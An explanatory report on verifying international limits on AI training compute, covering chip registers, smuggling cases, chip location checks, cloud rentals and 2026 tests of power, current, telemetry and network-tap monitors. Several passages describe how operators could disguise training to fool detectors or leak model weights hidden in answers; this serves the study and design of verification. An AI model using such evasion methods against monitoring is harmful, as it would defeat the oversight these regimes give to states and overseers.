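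The estimate is only as precise as its least certain input. If a verifier knows the exact chip count but knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the 90-day total could be anywhere from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 also works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer could halve its reported total by choosing how to count operations. MIRI's draft prevents this by using either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

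A chip count is most useful for setting an upper limit on the computing a site could have done. If each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, 10,000 of them running at full speed for a year could perform at most about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so a verifier could rule out a training run of 10²⁷ operations at that site that year. But the count would not show whether the owner had used the chips for one run of 10²⁶, a dozen runs of 10²⁵ or answering customers' questions.

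Large sites are also easier to find because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If the servers and cooling double that, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, while 1,000 need 1.4. MIRI's draft describes sites with more than 100,000 H100s as hard to hide and says that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. It describes detection as uncertain for sites with 1,000 chips and likely to be quite difficult for those with fewer than 100. The table applies these judgements, which are not based on tests, to 90-day training runs, using the same speed and utilisation as before.

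| Size of run | Chips needed | Power | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | Probably |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | Perhaps |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 450 kilowatts | Doubtful |
| 10²³ FLOP | 32 | 45 kilowatts | Unlikely |

A patient cheat needs even fewer chips. About 80 could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

### Two thresholds and what they would take to check

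Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission and accept additional safety duties, but it may still train and sell the model. MIRI's draft sets its main threshold ten times lower and uses it as a ban:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
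- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP for further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code and data in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

Developers had already passed the limit of 10²⁴ operations before MIRI proposed it. The draft estimates that 50 to 100 models exceeded it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but the draft limits compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. It sets the limit low to leave a margin for error. The draft calls its numbers best guesses.

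A ban at 10²⁴ is much harder to check than a duty at 10²⁵, because 320 hidden chips would be enough to break the ban in 90 days. The draft therefore regulates chips as well as training runs. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each state would have 120 days to find these groups, move them to declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a state could not hide chips by reporting them as scrap. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

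The draft sets the limit at 16 chips because a group of that size is slow. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. But ten hidden groups could reach 10²⁴ in 73 days if engineers found a way to make them work together efficiently. Linked groups would count as a single cluster under the draft, but a verifier would still have to discover the link. MIRI expects the 16-chip limit to be difficult to enforce and doesn't rely on states to declare everything voluntarily, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would compare the registers with sales records, intelligence and whistleblower reports.

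### Chips that go missing

American export controls are the closest thing to a real trial of chip tracking. The United States requires a licence to send its advanced AI chips to China, and prosecutors have brought several cases against people accused of evading this rule.

In October 2026 the authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company in California, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the alleged method. Lui told manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia or Singapore, to which exports did not need licences at the time, and freight companies then sent the servers on to China. One $7.6 million order was for 27 servers with H100 chips. A packing list showed that they had gone to Kuala Lumpur, but one of Lui's alleged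 accomplices later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers. If each held eight chips, as such servers usually do, the total would be roughly 8,500 chips, enough to reach the EU's threshold in about five weeks if one buyer had them all. The real total is uncertain because some of the servers contained older chips. The charges came about two years after the alleged shipments, which took place in 2023 and 2024 according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Investigators can build a strong criminal case from bank records and emails, but an agreement needs a warning before a buyer has finished training a model on the chips.

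Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, reports that prosecutors charged three people at the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to send at least $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China, and accused them of using fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. One of the accused, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, an inspector who counts boxes without checking their contents can report a full inventory after the chips have gone. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan also indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

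These cases can't show how many chips smugglers have moved, because they cover only the schemes that investigators found. Analysts who rely on official records can also overestimate China's compute if they count approved sales as deliveries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but that none had shipped.

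### Checking where a chip is

A chip that could prove its location would make false shipping papers less useful. One method is to send the chip a message and time its reply, which it signs with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply reaches Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent from there, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. That rules out China, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the secret key to another machine. The method also fails if the owner switches the chip off or disconnects it, although a missing reply would give inspectors a reason to visit.

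The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require location checks or something similar for advanced chips that leave the United States. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. A company that sells chips has a reason to understate how easily it could track them, so negotiators should not rely on the industry alone to judge what is feasible.

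At the end of November, Nvidia announced it would require some foreign cloud companies to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are for US government audits. Three days later, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law in early December.

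The bill may require much less than timed replies. Under the version a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead, and it would have up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move illegal equipment beforehand. The allegation about fake servers suggests that owners could also show inspectors fakes. To avoid both problems, inspectors would need to come at short notice and check each chip, for instance by having it identify itself electronically.

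A more basic limitation for an international agreement is that the bill covers only chips that leave the United States and would report their location to the American government. China would learn nothing about chips in American data centres, and might see the software as a means of spying. An agreement would need software that both sides could examine and that reported to both.

### Chips that one country owns and another uses

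Knowing where every AI chip is would not show who is using it. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but for several years they could apparently rent them abroad legally. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as companies there built data centres to serve customers in China. A location check on a chip in Malaysia would confirm that it was there, but not whether a customer in China was using it.

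In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on such rentals, intended to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS 2026). Anyone supplying chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), or about 758 H100s at 15,840 units each. At 40% utilisation, these chips would take 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and just over a year to reach 10²⁵. A Chinese company could therefore break MIRI's proposed limit using rented chips that need no licence under this part of the rule.

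Data centres that share work count as one site under the rule, which makes it harder to evade the limit by renting a little from each of several companies. Enforcement depends on data centres checking who owns their customers. A supplier that cannot get this information must resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule took effect on 19 November and also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Malaysian government plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A verifier could compare the two and ask for an explanation if a site declared 1,000 chips but used enough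 power for 5,000.

Lawyers still disagree about what was legal before November. BIS says its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that the export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. An international agreement would have to settle how to count rented compute. If it assigned compute to the country where the chips were, a state could exceed its limit by renting abroad. If it assigned compute to the user, every cloud company would have to keep reliable records of its customers and the companies behind them.

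### Chips made in China

China's own chip production also weakens the chokepoint, because chips that Chinese companies design and make at home do not appear in Nvidia's sales records or pass through foreign customs. MIRI's draft acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain that makes some notable AI chips, and it gives Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as one example of a cluster that states would have to declare. A foreign verifier could estimate production from the number of factories and their equipment, but the estimate would have a large margin of error unless China let monitors inside.

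The United States is trying to slow this production by restricting the machines it depends on. Another bill in the defence package, the Match Act, would further limit sales of chip-making tools to China and require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines there. ASML still expected China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland. Such controls may limit the number of Chinese chips, but they also give China a reason to build a supply chain that foreigners can neither block nor observe. The Chinese government says this has already begun. Controls can therefore make monitoring harder, and an agreement might have to offer China easier access to foreign chips in exchange for inspections of its own factories.

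### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Even if verifiers solved all these problems and knew exactly how much compute went into every model, they would not know what the models could do, because the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. MIRI's draft assumes it falls 3-fold each year, the lowest of the estimates Barnett collected; the highest was 60-fold. The table shows how much compute it would take after two years to match a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today.

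| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after two years | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ | 89 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1 |

The range is probably wide because researchers measure different things. For example, they may differ on whether to count better data and later stages of training as well as better algorithms. But even at the lowest estimate, a fixed chip limit would become too loose within a few years. With 3-fold improvement a year, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip after about two and a half years to keep the same control over capability. With 6-fold improvement, it would have to fall that far after about a year and a half.

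Progress can also come in jumps. A study cited in the draft found that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The agreement could keep up with steady progress by lowering its thresholds on a schedule, but a jump might make them obsolete before anyone outside the developer knew about it. Partly for this reason, MIRI would also ban research into more efficient methods, although such a ban would be much harder to verify than a chip count.

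Large clusters remain important as AI development becomes more efficient, because their owners can use the same improvements to build even better models. Chip counts may therefore still show which countries can lead long after they stop showing what a small group can build. Which of these matters more depends on whether the main danger comes from the world's most capable model or from any model above a certain level of capability.

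### Capability that training totals miss

Developers can improve a model in several ways that add little or nothing to its total training compute. One is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the answers of a larger one. Suppose a large model writes a million answers of 5,000 tokens each, and a developer trains an openly available model with 30 billion parameters on them. At six operations per parameter for each token, this training takes 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins. Sixteen H100s could do it in under two days. The smaller model might learn a great deal about the subjects the answers covered, though it would not acquire all of the larger model's abilities.

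The rules also differ on whether to count the compute that the large model used to write those answers. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes compute used to generate artificial training data in a model's total. MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, and writing answers does not adjust them. The same project could therefore have a different compute total under each set of rules.

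Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what worked, counts as training under the draft. But chips in such a run spend much of their time producing the attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers. This makes it harder for a verifier to tell from a data centre's activity whether anyone is training a model, which matters for the design of monitoring equipment.

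A model can also do better if it uses more compute while it runs, for instance by reasoning for longer or trying a problem 100 times and choosing the best answer. A training threshold doesn't count this compute. MIRI's draft cites OpenAI's o-series, which introduced the approach, as an early sign that the draft's focus on training may not be enough.

A chip count is, however, useful for estimating how many copies of a model a state could run at once. Running a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Even at a tenth of their top speed, 10,000 chips could produce 5 million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 copies generating 50 tokens a second each. Sixteen chips could support only 160 copies. A state that wanted a very large workforce of AI systems would still need many chips, even if it had trained the model cheaply or stolen it.

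Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a limit on training cannot undo the release. The draft leaves existing large open models in use and limits further training of them to 10²³ FLOP, which is meant only to prevent major changes. About 32 chips could reach that limit in 90 days, so the verifier would be looking for sites of the size that MIRI considers hardest to find.

### Whether AI development can be verified

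In the paper that rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, Koonin argues that AI has no physical chokepoint, because chips are on sale, the methods are in published papers, and anyone with "a credit card and a cloud account" can begin, so a bedroom could serve as a laboratory. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, they judge that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort.

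The cost of compute helps settle the factual part of this disagreement. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $17,000, one of 10²⁴ costs $1.7 million, and one of 10²⁶ costs $170 million. Renting compute with a credit card, as Koonin describes, is therefore realistic for the smallest run but not for the largest, which would also require a cloud company to reserve tens of thousands of chips for one customer. His claim that there are no chokepoints is wrong for the largest systems, because so few companies make the chips and the machines needed to manufacture them. The smuggling cases support his warning that buyers evade export controls by going through third countries, but they also show that Chinese buyers could not simply order the chips they wanted.

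The two sides disagree less about the present than their conclusions suggest. Harack and colleagues also say that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, and that satellites and spies cannot reliably reveal what a rival's chips are computing. Their optimism depends on equipment that would confirm what a data centre had done without exposing the data, and on governments being willing to install it. Koonin treats the difficulty of verification as inherent to AI, though he thinks research into how models work internally could eventually make oversight easier.

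Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small data centres, efficiency may improve quickly, and an agreement might have to cover secret military uses. They still expect verification to work for sites that take part. But they rely on satellites and intelligence to find undeclared sites, and these methods are least likely to detect small ones. They also warn that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement would have to cover those too or accept that some AI work would escape it. This leaves Koonin's doubts about small and hidden projects largely unanswered.

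The positions reverse on weapons. Koonin opposes a comprehensive treaty but supports narrow agreements on autonomous weapons, on the use of AI to design biological or chemical weapons, and on AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems. He thinks these agreements would be easier to verify and that more governments would see the case for restraint. Harack and colleagues consider rules for AI-enabled weapons the hardest to verify of the agreements they examine, and they expect the prospects for verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" after five years. They reason that weapons are mobile and secret, and that a weapon's software can change after an inspection. Their reasoning on verification is more convincing, because Koonin does not explain how an inspector would confirm that a drone could not choose its own targets.

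Koonin's other objections are political. He expects democracies to obey a treaty openly while authoritarian states treat it as optional. That argument would be much weaker if verification worked, because each side could then see whether the other was complying. He also doubts that any government could hold back AI development for long against the wishes of the doctors, farmers, software developers and many others who gain from better AI. This objection would apply even with perfect verification. It is strong against MIRI's ban, which would forbid new models of a size that developers had already released by 2025. It is much weaker against a rule that only requires developers to declare large training runs, since nobody would have to give up a useful model to comply.

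## Tests of equipment that monitors AI data centres

The monitoring equipment that Harack and colleagues rely on is still at an early stage. In 2026 researchers tested some of it on single chips and in simulations, and published a design for a device that would monitor a data centre's network traffic.

Baker and colleagues describe six possible sources of evidence, which they call layers of verification. Three are technical and three depend on people.

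| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and models a chip has used | The verifier may have to trust chips that a rival designed or made |
| Network taps | Copies of data that pass between chips, or in and out of a site | Complete coverage would require redesigned networking hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical measurements, such as power use | They cannot show what the chips computed without other checks |
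| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Slips and contradictions in what staff say | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that each could verify compliance if the others failed. They also protect one another, since a state that tampered with its chips would need engineers, who might reveal it. The three human layers are less independent than the technical ones, because a state that silenced its staff would weaken all three.

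Chip features would give the clearest view of what a data centre computes. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, could stop the operator from skipping the certificate. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a hostile state. They cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

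Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems. Engineers can fit them to existing data centres and design them for security without slowing the chips. The operator would still worry that a foreign device might spy on its work or sabotage it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, public design. The operator would scan each device, take a random sample apart, keep the devices off the internet and limit how much data leaves them. The verifier would use suppliers it trusts and seal the devices in cases that would reveal tampering.

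### The rhythm of training

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync. About once a second, they compute and then exchange results, and power use falls by around 30% during the exchange. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, has no such shared cycle because requests arrive and finish at different times. A power meter where electricity enters a site could therefore detect training without access to any code.

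In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated data centres. In each simulation, 90% of the site's peak AI power went either to one large training run or to inference, and the rest to small training jobs. The verifier owned the meter, while the operator controlled everything behind it and knew how the detector worked.

The detector has to follow a rhythm that drifts, since one overheated chip can slow all the others. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow faint, wandering signals. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping slices, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each slice, and looks for the path through the slices with the highest score:

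*V* = (1/*N*) × (Σ*Lⱼ* − λΣ|*kⱼ* − *kⱼ*₋₁|).

Here *N* is the number of slices, *Lⱼ* is how far the path's frequency stands out in slice *j*, *kⱼ* is the position of that frequency on the scale, and λ is the penalty for each step up or down. A steady or slowly drifting rhythm scores well, while random peaks score badly because a path that follows them keeps jumping. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows without the large training run would exceed it.

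The trial used 200 windows at each level of drift. The detector caught all the training when there was little drift and 96% when there was the most. A simpler method that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98% with no drift but only 23% at a moderate level. The meter can be fairly basic, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When it averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%, because the high and low parts of a one-second cycle largely cancelled out.

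An operator can lower these rates by disguising its training. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the detector still caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of them. The strongest disguise they found, a variation on one of the eight, hid 73% of windows. It made the model learn less from the same amount of computation, without slowing the chips. In a trial with a language model of only 30 million parameters, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after tuning the training method. If the higher figure held for large models, a 100-day run would take 193 days on the same chips, but the extra compute a leading developer would need could be quite different.

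A long training run also gives the verifier many chances to notice it. To combine the evidence, the detector compares each five-minute window with 5,000 windows of permitted work. If a share *p* of those look at least as much like training, it multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

1 / (2√*p*).

The detector raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. A window that looks more like training than 99% of permitted ones has a *p* of 0.01 and multiplies the total by 5, so five in a row, or 25 minutes, would trigger an alarm. A typical permitted window has a *p* of 0.5 and multiplies the total by 0.71. If permitted windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 0.1% however long the test runs.

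Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs under the strongest disguise. The detector caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so a longer test would not have caught them. An operator willing to accept the disguise's drawbacks would therefore have roughly a one-in-eight chance of escaping this detector permanently.

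### Sensors on single chips

A sensor closer to the chip picks up more detail. In *Workload identification with physical side channels for AI governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables and took about 10 million readings a second. According to Kimpson and colleagues, software trained on these readings correctly separated training from inference and non-AI work in 97% of recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp also measured four ways to disguise a workload, which cut training speed by between 28% and 69%.

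In *Detecting hidden ML training with zero-overhead telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip using telemetry, the readings a chip reports about its own power, memory and activity. Telemetry needs no new equipment, but it comes from hardware and software that the operator controls. A verifier could instead use its own probes on cables, but would need one per chip to get the same detail across a whole site.

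Both methods rely on examples of training, and they can fail against a disguise missing from those examples. Kimpson and colleagues report that Rahman and Tajdari's detection fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest disguised cases. Gargiulo and Kulp's detection fell to between 48% and 88% against one unfamiliar disguise, but their second test raised it to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a different method that needs no examples of training. The operator declares everything a chip will do, and the verifier records the chip doing it. Software learns the patterns of the declared work from these recordings and flags anything else. Kimpson clamped a probe to one supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work with a small, 168-million-parameter model. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating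 answers and sitting idle.

The monitor examined current in five-second windows and raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. Kimpson embedded 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in workloads declared as inference. The monitor caught all of them, typically within 3 seconds, although 47 began while an alarm was already active. Across five kinds of disguise, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training.

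| Study | Measurement | Tested on | Training without disguise | Training with disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power entering a site | Simulated data centres | At least 96% of windows caught | At least 87% of runs caught within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in power cables | One H200 chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% against one unfamiliar disguise; at least 98% with a second test |
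| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own telemetry | Nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% in the hardest cases |
| Kimpson | Current in one supply cable | One H200 chip | 100% of windows caught | At least 99.9% of windows caught |

These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different tasks, disguises and units of measurement. Kimpson's monitor also had an honest and complete recording of the declared work, which a foreign verifier might lack.

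When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Inspectors would notice that failure, but with a different gap in the recording, the monitor missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. A recording contaminated with training could also stop it from raising alarms. Kimpson concludes that a verifier must witness the recording, spread it over several sessions and regularly give the monitor some known training to check that it still responds. Several sessions are necessary because a monitor that relied on a recording from one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

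An alarm from this monitor does not prove that anyone trained a model. It also flagged non-AI programs, and training whose results Kimpson deliberately discarded. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which needs an explanation but does not prove a violation.

The false-alarm rate is still uncertain. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. It raised no alarms during that half-hour of inference, but this is too short a period to rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 alarms an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. The verifier would have to combine readings from many chips, and Kimpson did not test this.

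### Recording network traffic

A network tap can provide evidence about what the chips actually computed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a device that would sit on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would use hashes, short codes calculated from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash alone. The process has five steps:

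1. The device calculates hashes of the data entering and leaving the site and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator keeps the original data.
3. The verifier later chooses some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which checks them against the hashes and repeats the declared computation.
5. The facility tells the verifier whether the results match, without showing it the data.

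The operator cannot alter its records after step 1 without being detected, because the altered data would no longer match the hash. It does not know in advance which records the verifier will choose. With 3,200 random checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, however much traffic the site handles. If the operator misreports only 0.01%, the chance falls to 27%, and the verifier would need about 32,000 checks to reach 96%.

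Neither country has to trust a processor that the other supplies. The traffic travels as light through optical fibres, and simple splitters give each side a copy to check. The operator can confirm that only correct hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them. Some steps need random numbers, which could carry a hidden message if one side chose them. Each side therefore locks in a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. It also sends data on a fixed schedule so that the timing reveals as little as possible.

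The device monitors only the site's external connections, so it could not directly stop an operator from training a forbidden model inside. It would make sending the model out unnoticed harder, but other monitoring would have to prevent someone from carrying a disk out or installing a hidden transmitter. Someone could also hide data in the small differences permitted in a model's answers. In the worst case the paper considers, a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would largely prevent this kind of leak. The paper's team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers, but has not yet tested the full design on hardware.

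A state could also limit network traffic instead of recording it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token, the group needs to send out only about 1 megabyte a second. At that speed, sending a one-terabyte model's weights once would take more than 11 days, and the groups in an ordinary large training run must exchange comparable amounts of data repeatedly. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code. But the limit would also hamper permitted work with images or video, and it would become less reliable as developers learned to train models with less communication.

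### Re-running declared work in private

A verifier can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The operator saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and records the data, code and settings used between them. The verifier picks some intervals at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

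Suppose the operator saves a checkpoint every hour during a 100-day run, which gives 2,400 intervals. Repeating 48 of them takes 2% of the original compute. If the operator falsified 5% of the intervals, the verifier has a 91% chance of choosing at least one falsified interval. But the verifier will probably have far fewer chips than the operator. With 1% as many, working at the same efficiency, the verifier would take 200 days to repeat 48 hours of training. If the operator saved a checkpoint every six minutes, the verifier could repeat 48 intervals in 20 days, but the operator would have to store ten times as many copies of the model, which is 24,000 terabytes for a one-terabyte model.

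The results may differ slightly even if the operator is honest, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier therefore has to allow small differences, which a dishonest operator may exploit. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might fabricate convincing records of training it never did, and list better tests for detecting such records among the unsolved problems.

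If the verifier uses the same kind of chip as the operator, a hidden flaw in the chip may also falsify the test. The verifier could imitate the chips in software, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would be about 10,000 times more expensive. That could work for tiny samples but not for hours of training. The operator could instead convert its code to run on the verifier's chips, and the verifier could check that the results were close enough.

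Re-running training requires the model, data and code. Researchers have proposed three ways to keep them private:

- Under Baker and colleagues' plan, the verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the operator supervises their use and controls everything that leaves the building.
- Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. It would run tests on encrypted data and release only the results.
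- Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that each side provide computers it trusts and that the two sides cross-check the results.

Cankaya's plan does not require a single computer that both sides trust, which may be the hardest thing to build. The two sides would still need strict controls on what each computer could reveal.

Re-running declared jobs can confirm that they took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. To detect undeclared work, Baker and colleagues propose comparing the declared work with the site's power use. Secret work might make declared jobs run slower than expected, raise power use above what those jobs need, or change the pattern of power use. Kimpson reports that total power use puts a much tighter limit on hidden work once the verifier can re-run the declared jobs. Using meters and re-running together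 would therefore be stronger than using either alone, provided the parties agreed to give the verifier the necessary access.

### From an alarm to a proven violation

Suppose a detector monitors 100 honest sites, starts a fresh test at each one every day, and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each test. The expected number of false alarms a year is

100 × 365 × 0.001 = 36.5,

or about three a month. In 2,000 simulated days without the large training run, Kimpson and colleagues' detector raised three false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate between 0.05% and 0.44%. For 100 sites, that range means between 18 and 161 false alarms a year.

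The verifier could reduce the number of false alarms by running each test for the whole year. With a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per test, 100 sites would then produce one every ten years on average. But the running total usually falls during honest windows, typically by a factor of about 10²⁴ over an honest day. A test that continued from that lower total would be slow to detect a disguised training run that began the next morning. Restarting the test daily gives an earlier warning but causes more false alarms.

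A second sensor could help screen out false alarms. If it had the same 0.1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were independent of the first sensor's, both would raise a false alarm at the same site on the same day about once in 27 years across the 100 sites. Real sensors would do so more often, because some permitted work has a regular rhythm, as training does. For example, answering a large batch of stored questions may look like training to both sensors. Re-running the declared work would be a better check, because it would test what the chips had done instead of measuring the same rhythm again.

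Detecting training is also only one part of detecting a violation. The verifier must know that the site exists, the sensor must catch the run, and the other parties must accept the finding. If each probability assumes success at the previous stage, the overall detection probability is

*D* = *P*(site known) × *P*(run caught) × *P*(finding accepted).

Suppose the verifier knows about half of the sites where a violation might take place, and the other parties accept 60% of correct findings. Combined with Kimpson and colleagues' result of 87%, this gives 0.5 × 0.87 × 0.6, or about 26%. The 50% and 60% are only illustrations. The 87% comes from simulations and might not hold in practice.

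In this example, a perfect sensor would raise the overall figure only to 30%. Knowing 90% of the sites would raise it to 47%, and getting 90% of correct findings accepted would raise it to 39%. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reached 32%. A perfect sensor alone would not meet that threshold in this example, but the existing sensor would if the verifier knew about 62% of the sites.

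### How soon the equipment could be ready

Three studies estimate which methods states could use and how quickly they could introduce them: Harack and colleagues (Oxford, 2025), Baker and colleagues (mainly RAND, 2025), and Scher and Thiergart (MIRI, 2024).

| Method | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| New security features in chips | Several years before enough chips have them | Severe security problems remain | About 3–5 years |
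| Devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused work | Could be fitted to existing chips, but technical problems remain | 2–5 years for a secure processor beside each chip |
| Re-running declared work | Requires a neutral data centre | Requires trusted computers and better tests for false records | 1–5 years |
| Evidence from staff | Quick to set up but possibly unreliable | Usable with relatively little preparation | Whistleblower programmes within a year |

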